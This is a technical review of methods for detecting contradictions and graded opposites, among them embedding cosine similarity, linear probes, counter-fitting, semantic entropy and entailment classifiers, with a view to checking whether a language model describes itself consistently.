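*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test that includes opposites without a negation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote sentences, each built around one of 1,200 words. It then made new versions of each sentence by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing one word with an antonym, adding a negation, or writing paraphrases of the whole sentence. The table gives the average angle in degrees between the embeddings of the original and new sentences. A smaller angle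 means a higher cosine similarity.

| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Negation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 18.1 | 27.2 | 38.5 | 42.6 |
| SimCSE | 9.4 | 21.0 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3 | 12.4 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 27.2 |
| Llama 2 | 12.9 | 16.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Mistral | 11.2 | 14.9 | 19.7 | 25.9 |
| OLMo | 13.8 | 18.7 | 24.5 | 31.2 |
| OpenELM | 8.6 | 9.9 | 13.0 | 20.1 |

In all seven models, the sentence with an antonym was closer to the original than a paraphrase was. It was also closer than the sentence with a negation, so conflicts without a "not" were harder to detect by similarity. For SBERT, the angles correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.89 for the antonym and 0.74 for the paraphrase. A program that treated a higher score as a sign of agreement would wrongly judge the antonym sentence to agree with the original more than the paraphrase does.

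Opposite statements likely score as more similar than paraphrases because an antonym swap changes one word and a paraphrase changes many. When Mahajan and colleagues changed only one word, an antonym always produced a larger angle between embeddings than a synonym did. The gap was large for SimCSE and tiny for OpenELM. So the embeddings do reflect the opposition, but differences in wording easily outweigh it. A model's descriptions of itself in separate conversations rarely differ by just one word. "I am outspoken" would probably score higher against "I am reserved" than against "I tell people what I think even when they'd rather not hear it".

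Kersting and colleagues also report results that look better for cosine similarity. A language model rewrote the second of two neighbouring sentences from the regulations, either keeping its meaning or changing it drastically. A program then compared the embedding of each two-sentence passage with that of the closest passage in the original text. Excluding the cases it left undecided, the program detected 75% of the drastic changes. This rose to 93% when it compared only the shift in the embedding from one sentence to the next, which reduced the influence of the unchanged first sentence. But for the faithful rewrites, the model was told to change the wording only slightly. The angles in the table suggest that freer paraphrases would make the test much harder.

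*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares the effects of noise and negation on a sentence's embedding. It reports that only some embedding models could separate sentences with the same meaning from sentences with different meanings. It also suggests that a single similarity score may miss a change that affects only a small part of the embedding.

### Information that cosine similarity hides

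A method can still detect a change that affects only a small part of the embedding if it uses that part. Suppose two lists have 100 entries, each either 1 or −1, and differ in three places. Their cosine similarity is (97 − 3)/100, or 0.94, but a classifier that puts all its weight on those three entries can always tell the lists apart.

SONAR has a decoder that turns embeddings back into text. Kersting and colleagues blended the embeddings of two sentences, one about terrible food and slow service and the other about excellent food and prompt service. At the halfway point, the decoder produced a sentence about excellent food and slow service. It could hardly have done this unless the embeddings recorded the difference between "terrible" and "excellent".

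Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, question more generally whether cosine similarity is the right measure. They compared several embeddings of each sentence, including the average of its word-piece embeddings and the embedding of a special marker that stands for the whole sentence. In two models, Electra and DeBERTa, these two embeddings were almost at right angles, but simple classifiers did about equally well with either one on a benchmark of 216 language tasks. In RoBERTa, the two embeddings were close together, but the classifiers' results with them were very different.

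Nastase and Merlo conclude that linguistic information is encoded in weighted combinations of an embedding's entries, which cosine similarity doesn't reflect. But they didn't test opposites, and their models all belong to the BERT family and lack the extra training that makes sentence embeddings suitable for similarity scores. They also compared embeddings of the same sentence produced by two methods, whereas in practice people compare two sentences embedded by the same method. The study gives good reason to distrust cosine similarity as a measure of shared information, but it doesn't show how badly it does at finding conflicts.

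Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, looked directly for opposition in the internal activations of three language models, Pythia-70M (6 layers), GPT-2 (12 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers). They took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of five categories: synonyms, antonyms, a word then a more general term (dog, animal), a word then a more specific one (dog, beagle), and unrelated words. They put each pair into neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected" and recorded the activations at every layer. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to identify the relation from the activations. No word appeared in both the training and test pairs.

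This table gives the probe's accuracy at its best layer for each relation. Guessing at random would score 0.20.

| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Synonyms | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Followed by a more general word | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Followed by a more specific word | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated words | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

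Antonymy was the easiest of the four meaning relations to recover in every model, and in Llama the probe almost always got it right. The information was spread broadly around the middle layers, and no single layer clearly held it. Cosine similarity, by contrast, separated synonyms from antonyms only slightly at Pythia's input and not in its later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama, the scores for all the relations became nearly identical, apart from a slight difference in Llama's last layer.

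The probe used activations from a sentence that contained both words, so the model could compute their relation. For the cosine test, Diera and Scherp left out these sentences and compared the words' vectors. The results show that a model can represent opposition when both words are in the same input. They are weaker evidence that the opposition can be recovered from two embeddings computed separately, which a fast search through a transcript would use.

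In Luisto's experiments, each word had its own embedding. A small neural network distinguished synonyms from antonyms with an accuracy of 0.85 on words it hadn't seen in training when it used embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and 0.65 when it used word2vec, a much older model. A linear classifier did no better than chance with either. This would be expected if the classifier's input was the difference between the two embeddings, because swapping the words reverses the sign of the difference without changing whether they are antonyms.

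Diera and Scherp also tested whether particular features carry the information. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once, and selected the 256 features most useful to the probe. Adding the features for antonymy to unrelated pairs in Llama raised the share that the probe classified as antonyms by 79 percentage points. Removing them from real antonym pairs made the probe stop classifying the pair as antonyms in 62% of cases. In the smaller models the effects were weak or unstable. The experiment measured only the probe's classifications, so it doesn't show that Llama uses these features when it generates text.

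The test is also limited for words of degree, because only 11% of the word pairs were adjectives and WordNet doesn't record how strongly two words contrast. The probe may recognise familiar pairs of opposites very well but still be unable to detect that "lukewarm" is nearer to "cold" than "hot" is.

### A probe for incoherent statements

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) tried a similar method on whole statements. Lee wrote 85 statements in 17 families, each with an original that is contradictory, paradoxical or puzzling, three rewordings of it, and a coherent statement on the same topic. One original describes an object as "entirely red and not red at the same time", and its coherent counterpart describes the object as red on one side and not red on the other. Lee ran each statement through Google's Gemma 3 4B and trained a probe at each layer to separate the coherent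 statements from the rest.

At layer 18 the probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two groups, so guessing scores 0.50 even though 68 of the 85 statements were not coherent. Lee always tested the probe on families it hadn't seen in training. Classifiers that used only a statement's length, or its words and letter sequences, scored at most 0.54, so the probe wasn't just detecting words such as "not".

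When Lee asked the model itself to label the statements, it did worse than the probe. It called 58 of them paradoxes, including half of the plain contradictions, and correctly labelled only 41% of the coherent ones. Its activations apparently contained information that it didn't use well in its answers, though the probe had the advantage of training on labelled examples.

The study is far from providing a detector for conflicting self-descriptions. It covers one small model and 17 families of statements. All the coherent statements were written as controls, so the probe may have learned some other difference between controls and originals. Only 24 of the incoherent statements are contradictions, some with an explicit negation. The others include the liar paradox and the question of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. Each incoherent statement also contains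 its own conflict, whereas "I am outspoken" and "I keep my opinions to myself" are each coherent alone, so a probe would have to process them together.

### Pushing antonyms apart

One repair is to change the embeddings themselves. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found that the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, included "cheaper" and "inexpensive" as well as "pricey" and "costly". Their method, counter-fitting, starts from finished embeddings and a list of antonyms and synonyms. It then moves the words to reduce a total cost. With the settings they used, the costs for two words u and v come to

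antonyms: max(0, cos(u, v))

synonyms: 1 − cos(u, v)

A third penalty discourages words that were originally neighbours from moving apart, so that the embeddings keep most of the information learned from text. With the invented counts above, "hot" and "cold" would start with a penalty of 0.92, which would fall to 0 once their embeddings were at right angles.

Mrkšić and colleagues ran counter-fitting with 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, which took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, neither "cheaper" nor "inexpensive" was among the nearest neighbours of "expensive". On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the rank correlation between GloVe's scores and the human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58. Counter-fitting also corrected some pairs that weren't on the lists, because moving one word affects its neighbours.

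Counter-fitting doesn't account for degree. The penalty for an antonym pair falls to 0 once the two vectors are at right angles, whether the words are mild or extreme. For a system that handles restaurant requests, Mrkšić and colleagues also treated all the possible values of a category as antonyms, including "Chinese" and "Indian". If the prices were "cheap", "moderate" and "expensive", "moderate" would end up as far from "expensive" as "cheap" is. Counter-fitted embeddings are better at finding synonyms, but a low score still doesn't reveal a conflict, because unrelated words are also expected to have a cosine of 0.

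Counter-fitting moves each pair of words without considering how the pair relates to other words, according to *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017). Its successor, Attract-Repel, does consider this, but it still depends on lists of synonyms and antonyms, and such lists have large gaps. Mohammad and colleagues looked at practice questions for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, that ask which of several words contrasts most with a given word. WordNet's antonym lists lacked more than 90% of the correct pairs.

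### Classifiers and training on contrasts

A classifier can learn from examples to recognise opposites, including words that are on no list. The one that filtered the Turkish graph reads two terms together and labels them as synonyms, antonyms or co-hyponyms, meaning different members of one category. Tosun and colleagues trained it on 843,000 labelled pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 98% of the labels, at a total cost of about $65. The classifier's F1 score was 0.92 for antonyms and 0.83 for synonyms. These scores mostly measure agreement with Gemini, so the classifier would be marked correct for repeating Gemini's consistent mistakes.

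Classifiers that separate English synonyms from antonyms do worse on words that were not in their training pairs. Among the several classifiers whose results Luisto lists, the best F1 score was 0.94 when words from the training pairs could reappear in the test and 0.89 when they could not. With ordinary embeddings, which had no prior training on antonyms, the best scores were 0.90 and 0.79. Part of the higher scores therefore came from memorizing particular words.

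A separate class for antonyms doesn't capture degrees of opposition either. Luisto remarks that "big" and "small" seem more antonymic than "huge" and "small", although both pairs get the same label. The Turkish labels have a more serious problem for conflict detection, because Tosun and colleagues told Gemini to accept only exact synonyms and to file near-synonyms under co-hyponyms. That class therefore contains pairs like "cat" and "dog", which exclude each other, and probably pairs like "good" and "excellent", which don't. Flagging the whole class would raise many false alarms, and ignoring it would miss most contraries.

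Training on contrasting pairs combines the two approaches. Tosun and colleagues gave an embedding model about 55,000 examples, each with a term, a synonym and some "hard negatives", similar-looking terms that should score lower. The training rewards the model when the synonym's cosine similarity to the term is high compared with that of the other terms. After training, the model ranked the correct synonym first for 90% of test terms. That figure doesn't show how much training changed the antonyms' scores, since an antonym could still rank second every time. Antonyms served as hard negatives, but adding co-hyponyms (different members of the same category) made the results worse.

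This training only requires the synonym to score higher than the negatives. It doesn't specify how much lower "lukewarm" should score than "cold" in comparison with "hot". That would require examples with graded judgments, such as ratings of how strongly two words contrast.

Mohammad and colleagues tried to measure degrees of contrast. Most people would agree that "hot" and "cold" contrast more than "lukewarm" and "cold", which contrast more than "penguin" and "clown". Their program starts from known opposites and uses a thesaurus to extend them to related words. For example, "hot" and "cold" lead to "tropical" and "freezing". It then ranks the pairs by how reliable this link is and how often the two words occur close together, because writers often mention opposites together. On 790 of the GRE questions, it was right on 76% of those it attempted and 63% of all the questions, compared with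 20% for guessing.

That was a strong result for its time, but the program's degree of contrast does not measure distance on a scale. It ranks "top" and "down" as more contrasting than "top" and "low" because the first pair occurs together more often, which may have more to do with common phrases than with height. A conflict detector needs the boundary between "lukewarm" and "cold", and how often writers use the two words together is a poor guide to it.

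## Tests of scores that compare repeated answers

A tester can also ask a model the same question many times and measure how well the answers agree. The majority vote described earlier does this for answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers. Free text is harder to compare, because "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer in different words. Researchers designed most of these scores to catch factual errors, on the theory that a model making something up will often make up something different each time. The scores could also show whether a model describes itself the same way each time, but only if they distinguish answers that conflict from answers that merely differ.

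### An operator and an aggregator

Most of these scores follow one template, which Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, set out in three steps:

1. Sample N answers, y₁ to yₙ, to a question x.
2. Compare every pair of answers with an operator s, which gives a table of values Sᵢⱼ = s(yᵢ, yⱼ | x).
3. Combine the table into one number with an aggregator F, so that the score is U = F(S).

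Ten answers make 45 pairs, and the operator gives each pair a value. It serves as Pres and colleagues' consistency function φ when both inputs are the same question. If the operator gives "excellent" and "terrible" the same value as "excellent" and "very good", no aggregator can distinguish the two pairs afterwards.

Researchers have mostly worked on how to combine comparisons between answers into a score, and have borrowed the method for comparing two answers from other tasks. That method is usually an entailment classifier or the cosine similarity of the two answers' embeddings. The embeddings come from either a separate sentence encoder or the internal states of the model that wrote the answers.

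In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) use a language model to compare answers one fact at a time. If an answer gives 1978, 1986 and 2006 as the years when Argentina won the World Cup, their program writes a question about the years and has a model answer it. GPT-4.1-mini then judges whether the new answer, say 1978, 1986 and 2022, matches the original. This keeps the rest of the sentence from influencing the comparison. But the program finds facts to check by tagging names or parts of speech, so it may miss a claim that no single word expresses, such as "I keep my opinions to myself".

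### Semantic entropy

The best-known of these scores is semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over groups of equivalent meaning. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version that works even if the model doesn't reveal the probabilities of its answers. Two answers share a group only if each entails the other, according to an entailment classifier or a language model. If p₁ to pₖ are the shares of the answers in the k groups, the semantic entropy is

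H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

H is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing. It rises as the answers spread over more groups or more evenly among them. With natural logarithms, H is measured in nats.

Suppose a tester asks a model ten times how good an essay is, and the model answers "very good" five times, "good" three times and "fair" twice. "Very good" entails "good", but "good" doesn't entail "very good", so the two answers go into separate groups even though an essay can be both. The entropy over the three groups is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 1.03 nats.

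If the model had answered "excellent" five times, "terrible" three times and "mediocre" twice, the entropy would also be 1.03, because entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups. It shows that answers differ, but not whether they are opposed or how far apart they are. It can therefore rank two models in the wrong order. A model that says "I am outspoken" five times and "I keep my opinions to myself" five times has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69, so it is rated more consistent than the model that varies between "very good", "good" and "fair".

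The formula also gives the same score whichever answer is in the minority. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) tested a system that commits to a model's top answer and checks it against two others, one from the same model with an altered prompt and one from a different model. Whenever the three answers split two to one, the entropy is about 0.64. But the committed answer was wrong 45% of the time when one of the checks agreed with it, and 79% of the time when the two checks agreed with each other but not with it.

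Ten answers may also be too few. McCabe and colleagues found that semantic entropy based on ten answers was on average lower than the value based on 100, because rare meanings often don't turn up in a small sample. To correct for this, they drew on a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If n answers fall into k groups, and f of those groups contain only one answer, the estimated number of groups is

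kn / (n − f)

For example, if ten answers split into groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the estimated number of meanings is 4 × 10 / 8 = 5, which suggests that one meaning hasn't appeared yet.

A rare answer can reveal a conflict, but a small sample may miss it. If a model calls itself outspoken 95% of the time and reserved 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten answers will all say "outspoken".

### A score that registers opposition

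Kernel language entropy, a later score, keeps more of the operator's output. It treats the answers as a network in which similar answers have stronger links. In the version that McCabe and colleagues used, an entailment classifier compares each pair in both directions, and each direction adds 1 to the link for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. Equivalent answers therefore have a link of 2, and contradictory answers have no link. With the link strengths in a table W, the program computes

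L = D − W, then K = e^(−0.3L)

where D is a table with each answer's total link strength on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One can think of K as describing how heat spreads through the network in a short time. The program scales K's eigenvalues so that they sum to 1, then takes their entropy with the same formula as before. The result is low if heat reaches all the answers easily and high if it stays trapped in separate clusters.

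The table compares the two scores on the invented answers above, on the assumption that the classifier labels "very good", "good" and "fair" as neutral towards one another and every other pair of different answers as a contradiction.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 0.15 |
| 5 "outspoken", 5 "keep my opinions to myself" | 0.69 | 1.37 |
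| 5 "very good", 3 "good", 2 "fair" | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| 5 "excellent", 3 "terrible", 2 "mediocre" | 1.03 | 1.75 |

Kernel language entropy gives both sets of conflicting answers a higher score than the "very good" set, as a conflict detector should. It doesn't measure how far apart conflicting answers are, since "excellent" has no link to either "mediocre" or "terrible". It also depends on the classifier to separate neutral pairs from contradictions, which is difficult for words of degree such as "warm" and "hot".

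The published tests measure how well these scores find wrong answers to factual questions. In McCabe and colleagues' ranking of eleven scores, kernel language entropy shared the top places with two estimates of how many different meanings the model could produce. Knowing whether answers oppose each other may therefore add little to finding factual errors. It could matter much more for finding conflicts, but these tests don't measure that.

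### How the operators handle contradiction

Hoche and colleagues argue that the operator is the weak point, and they tested the usual operators on answers to factual questions. For contradictory pairs, they had a language model change only the key fact in 1,000 correct answers. They also found 491 pairs of correct and incorrect answers that end with the same four words. For equivalent pairs, they paired a question's shortest correct answer with its longest, and full sentences with bare names. The last column of the table gives the scores from an operator they trained themselves.

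| Pair | Example (shortened) | Usual operator | Trained operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory, one fact changed | Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* / Alfred Wallace wrote it | 0.91 (sentence encoder) | 0.45 |
| Contradictory, same ending | Heath Ledger played the role in the film / Jack Nicholson played the role in the film | 0.87 (internal states) | 0.35 |
| Equivalent, unequal length | Charles Darwin / Charles Darwin wrote it and published it in 1859 | 0.29 (entailment classifier) | 0.80 |
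| Equivalent, sentence and name | The capital of France is Paris / Paris | 0.27 (entailment classifier) | 0.57 |

As in the earlier tests of embeddings, the sentence encoder scores contradictory answers as similar because most of their words match. The internal states come from the last word of each answer, so the ending the answers share strongly influences them.

The entailment classifier's low scores are reasonable, because "Charles Darwin" doesn't entail that the book came out in 1859, so the two answers don't entail each other. But mutual entailment is a poor test of whether they agree about who wrote the book. It makes a model seem uncertain when it has only given the same answer at different lengths. A conflict detector could avoid this problem by checking for the contradiction label rather than for a lack of mutual entailment, because extra detail alone should only make a pair neutral.

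The operator that Hoche and colleagues trained is a sentence encoder that reads the question along with each answer. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer 3,160 questions ten times each, and a larger language model marked every answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two correct answers and one incorrect answer. At each step, the training took two correct answers, a and b, and an incorrect answer, c, and adjusted the encoder to reduce the penalty

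max(0, cos(a, c) − cos(a, b) + 0.2)

The penalty is 0 when the similarity between the two correct answers exceeds the similarity between the correct and incorrect answers by at least 0.2. Correct and incorrect answers to the same question usually share a topic and much of their wording, so the encoder must learn to focus on the part that answers the question. When the incorrect answers came from other questions instead, the training helped only about a third as much.

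The encoder needs correctness labels only for training. In use, it takes just the question and the answers. Hoche and colleagues argue that it learns whether answers are equivalent, not whether they are true. They gave it two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France, and it scored them 0.98, about the same as two sentences naming Paris. This is only one example, and the training never included a pair of incorrect answers, so it's less certain how the encoder scores two different mistakes.

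They then put the encoder into seven existing scores and tested each on 18 combinations of a model and a set of questions, for a total of 126 settings. They measured performance by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a score shows more uncertainty about a randomly chosen question the model got wrong than about a randomly chosen one it got right. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1.

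The trained encoder improved the AUROC in 120 of the 126 settings. The best mean AUROC rose from 0.68 with the usual operators to 0.76 with the encoder, and that of semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73. The encoder was also about 30 times faster than the entailment classifier, because it processes each answer once rather than each pair of answers. Leaving out the question lowered the best result only from 0.76 to 0.74, so most of the improvement came from training on correct and incorrect answers.

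Such a broad improvement is good evidence that the operator was limiting how well these scores worked. But better error detection doesn't show that the encoder recognises degrees of conflict. If the correct year is 1955, its training treats 1956 and 1855 as equally incorrect. The same training method also wouldn't work directly for self-descriptions, because there is no reference answer for marking "I am outspoken" as correct. A tester could still try the encoder trained on factual questions, but would have to check how it handles traits.

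### How often the groups are wrong

McCabe and colleagues compared automatic grouping of answers with human judgment on 131 questions that have more than one possible answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. The table shows how often each method agreed with that person about whether two answers belonged together.

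| Method | Questions with several meanings | Questions with one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | 85% | 89% |
| Language model as classifier | 84% | 80% |
| Embeddings, depending on settings | 66–82% | 60–80% |

A hundred answers make 4,950 pairs, so with an error rate of 15%, the classifier misjudges about 740 pairs per question. Only one person sorted the answers, so it's unclear how many of these pairs people would disagree on. The questions also mostly ask for the name of something, and agreement would probably be lower for answers like "fairly quick" and "quite quick".

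Merging two answers that conflict is worse for a conflict detector than splitting two that agree, because a wrong merge hides the conflict, while a wrong split causes a false alarm that someone can check. For example, if half the answers were "I am outspoken" and half were "I keep my opinions to myself", merging them would lower the entropy from 0.69 to 0.

In Chejarla's audit of 200 pairs of short answers that an entailment classifier had merged, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. In the same tests, grouping answers by entailment detected errors slightly less well than grouping only answers that were identical apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. Exact matching seems adequate when the answer is a name, but it would be useless for self-descriptions, which a model can phrase in many ways.

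*HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) describes a system for detecting false answers to questions about images. The system links answers that entail each other and groups all answers connected by a chain of links. If the entailment classifier wrongly treated words that are close in degree as equivalent, such a chain could join "excellent" to "poor". To prevent antonyms from merging, the system also filters out contradictions, but this can work only if the classifier labels the antonyms as contradictory.

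Gautam and colleagues also group answers by cosine similarity, with a cutoff that the program sets to make error detection as accurate as possible. That cutoff may not match a reader's judgment of which answers mean the same thing. For example, the program would set a cutoff that merges "good" with "excellent" if that made error detection more accurate.

The order of the answers can also affect the groups. Chejarla's program compares each new answer with one representative of each existing group. Under its rule for dates, a missing month or day matches anything, so "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, even though those two dates don't match each other. The three answers form one group with an entropy of 0 if "2000" comes first, but two groups with an entropy of 0.64 if it comes last.

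Under mutual entailment, if A is equivalent to B and B is equivalent to C, then A is equivalent to C. A classifier's labels may not follow this rule, because it judges each pair separately.

### Labels that don't fit together

Wu and Last (2025), in *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, tested whether a classifier's labels for three sentences were logically consistent. They took a premise P and a hypothesis H from existing collections and replaced one word of H with an antonym from WordNet to make a second hypothesis, H′. They needed no human labels, because some combinations of labels are impossible whatever the sentences mean. For example, if P entails H, and H contradicts H′, then P must contradict H′.

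They tested four entailment classifiers and kept only cases where the classifier gave H and H′ the same label in both orders. The table shows how often the classifiers broke each rule on sentences from the collection introduced by Williams and colleagues.

| P and H | H and H′ | Rule for P and H′ | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | Must be entailment | 6–10% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | Must be contradiction | 26–35% |
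| Neutral | Entailment | Can't be contradiction | 2–5% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | Can't be entailment | 1–2% |

The classifiers most often broke the rule that is most important for detecting conflicts. In one example, a classifier labeled a premise as entailing both "Japan became the local supplier for Korea" and "Japan became the national supplier for Korea", but labeled those two sentences as contradicting each other. Such a violation means that at least one of the three labels is wrong, but doesn't show which one. Here, the error is probably the contradiction label, which treats "local" and "national" as mutually exclusive.

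In another example, the premise describes a gregarious man who is always ready to make friends. A classifier labelled the premise as entailing a sentence that calls him confident, and labelled that sentence as contradicting one that calls him shy. The premise should then also contradict the sentence that calls him shy, but the classifier labelled that pair neutral. A program that relied on the neutral label would miss the conflict between "gregarious" and "shy", neither of which is a negation.

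The classifiers labelled about 60% of the antonym swaps as contradictions in both directions and about 20% as entailments in both directions. Semantic entropy groups two answers together when each entails the other, so it would treat about one in five of these swaps as no change in meaning. One of the four classifiers, the DeBERTa model from the work that introduced semantic entropy, labelled between 17% and 21% of the swaps as mutual entailments, depending on the collection.

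Some of these labels are correct, because replacing a word with its listed antonym doesn't always change what a sentence claims. Wu and Last examined 100 of the mutual entailments and judged 20 to be mistakes, caused by double negation, fixed phrases and words with several meanings. The true number may be higher. They give "ride" and "walk" as an example of a swap that preserves meaning, but one of their sentences is about riding a roller coaster, where "walk" changes the meaning.

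Words of degree cause some of the mistakes. One classifier labeled "not very fat" as entailing "not very thin". Both descriptions fit a person of average build, but neither entails the other. Another classifier labeled "It's not likely you'll forget that" and "It's not improbable you'll forget that" as equivalent, though the first suggests a low probability and the second rules out a low probability. A classifier that checks only whether two descriptions can both be true will mistake compatible statements for equivalent ones.

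All four classifiers are small, and a current language model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But scores that compare many answers often use small classifiers to save time and money, since the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers.

### Models that repeat their mistakes

Even with a perfect operator, these scores would miss any mistake that a model makes every time. Chejarla found that when a model's top answer was wrong, a new answer from the same model repeated the mistake 41% to 77% of the time, depending on the set of questions. A different model gave the same wrong answer 19% to 44% of the time.

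Asking a second model helped. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.85 with two answers from one model and one from another, compared with 0.83 with ten answers from a single model. But a score that compares answers from different models no longer measures self-consistency.

In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of only 0.60 on seven sets of questions. Their model, Mistral 7B, made up answers to unanswerable questions so consistently that none of their uncertainty measures did much better than guessing. Their exact figures are doubtful because they counted an answer as correct if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.85 to that of a reference answer. The contradictory answers about Darwin and similar facts had an average similarity of 0.91 with a different encoder, so this method probably counted some wrong answers as correct.

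In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested a different kind of self-consistency by asking a model to produce something that met a condition, then asking the same model whether the result met it. For example, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" became the correct answer, then had to solve the new question. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a football pitch and listed its attributes, then denied that the line had all of them.

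They ran twelve such tests on ten models that were among the best available at the time, covering 491 concepts. Since guessing succeeds more often on some tests than on others, they adjusted the rate of agreement for chance:

adjusted agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

If a model agrees with itself 90% of the time on a yes-or-no test, where chance is 50%, its adjusted agreement is 0.8.

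They then compared each model's self-consistency with its tendency to make medical mistakes. The mistakes came from a collection of realistic cases in which clinicians had confirmed that a model's answer contained an error. For each model and medical concept, they calculated how many of these errors the model reproduced. More self-consistent models reproduced more of them, even after an adjustment for accuracy on standard medical exam questions. In their statistical model, a 0.1 increase in adjusted agreement is associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing an error.

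This makes sense if the same error affects both a model's answer and its check of that answer. A model that treats an incomplete list of warning signs as complete will leave out the same sign both times. The same could happen with a model's mistaken beliefs about itself.

However, the evidence for the link is fairly weak. It comes from differences between only ten models. Individual models did not make more mistakes on the concepts they applied more consistently. The study was also observational, so something else about the models could explain both results.

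The link was also much weaker without one of the twelve tests, in which the model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A model that approves almost anything would look consistent on many of the tests and might also accept medical advice that leaves out a warning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated self-consistency from this tendency to approve.

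## Tests of how models handle opposite and graded words

A detector can place a model's claims on a scale only if the model uses each word of degree in roughly the same way every time. If "likely" means 70% in one conversation and 45% in another, checking whether two claims' ranges overlap reveals little about whether the claims conflict. Researchers have tested how consistently models use such words, although few did so to detect conflicts.

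### An older test of opposites

People who hear "He is not tall" tend to infer that he is fairly short, but they are less inclined to infer from "He is not short" that he is fairly tall. The linguist Manfred Krifka attributes the difference to complexity. If "short" contains a hidden negation, then "not short" is a double negative, and a speaker who meant "tall" would have used the simpler word.

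Hénot-Mortier (2024), in *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused*, looked for this asymmetry in language models from 2018 to 2020. The test covered 107 pairs of opposite adjectives, including 48 pairs like lucky and unlucky, where a prefix marks the negative word. Those models are now outdated, but some consistency scores still use entailment classifiers of the same kind.

One task compared the probabilities that models assigned to two short texts, "He is not tall. She too is short" and "He is not short. She too is tall". The word "too" only makes sense if the first sentence implies something like the second. People infer "short" from "not tall" more readily than "tall" from "not short", so a model with the same asymmetry should assign the "not tall" text a higher probability. GPT-2, BERT and XLNet did, but RoBERTa didn't. In GPT-2, however, the difference came mostly from the first adjective,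 before the opposite appeared, so it may only reflect a low probability for the phrase "not short".

In another task, two entailment classifiers scored how strongly "He is not tall" entails "He is short", and how strongly "He is not short" entails "He is tall". DeBERTa's scores showed the same asymmetry as human judgments, while RoBERTa's showed the reverse. Word frequency explains part of the results. GPT-2 assigned higher surprisal to rarer adjectives, and negative adjectives are rarer. DeBERTa gave higher scores when the adjective in the conclusion was common, although word frequency doesn't affect whether the inference is valid.

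Both classifiers gave high scores in both directions, which matters more for conflict detection than the asymmetry does. They tended to infer "short" from "not tall" and "tall" from "not short". A classifier that does this will report a conflict between "He is not tall" and "He is not short", although both are true of a man of average height.

The last task compared embeddings. In a two-dimensional projection, the plain adjectives formed one cluster and the negated ones another, so "tall" was near "short" and "not tall" was near "not short". If the models had represented the effect of "not" properly, "not tall" would have been near "short".

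### When a weak word excludes a strong one

Zinova, Arps and colleagues (2025), in *Linking language model predictions to human behaviour on scalar implicatures*, tested negation with words of different strength. Calling someone "intelligent" can suggest that they are not "brilliant", so the researchers gave a small model, OPT-125m, prompts like "This student is intelligent. Put differently, this student is not" and recorded which word it ranked first. In 383 of 1,276 cases (30%), the model repeated the weaker word from the prompt, which in this example would mean calling the student both intelligent and not intelligent.

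In a follow-up experiment on a larger body of text, "not" lowered the model's score for the weak word in at least 99% of cases, but the strong word overtook it in only about a third. A current model would probably make this mistake far less often.

The study also produced a measure that could help a detector decide which pairs to treat as conflicting. Zinova and colleagues counted how often the model's ten most likely next words included the weak word when they also included the strong one. The more often this happened, the less people tended to infer "not the strong word" from the weak one (a correlation of −0.51). Apparently, people are less likely to treat two words as mutually exclusive when the words can easily replace each other. But the correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between pairs.

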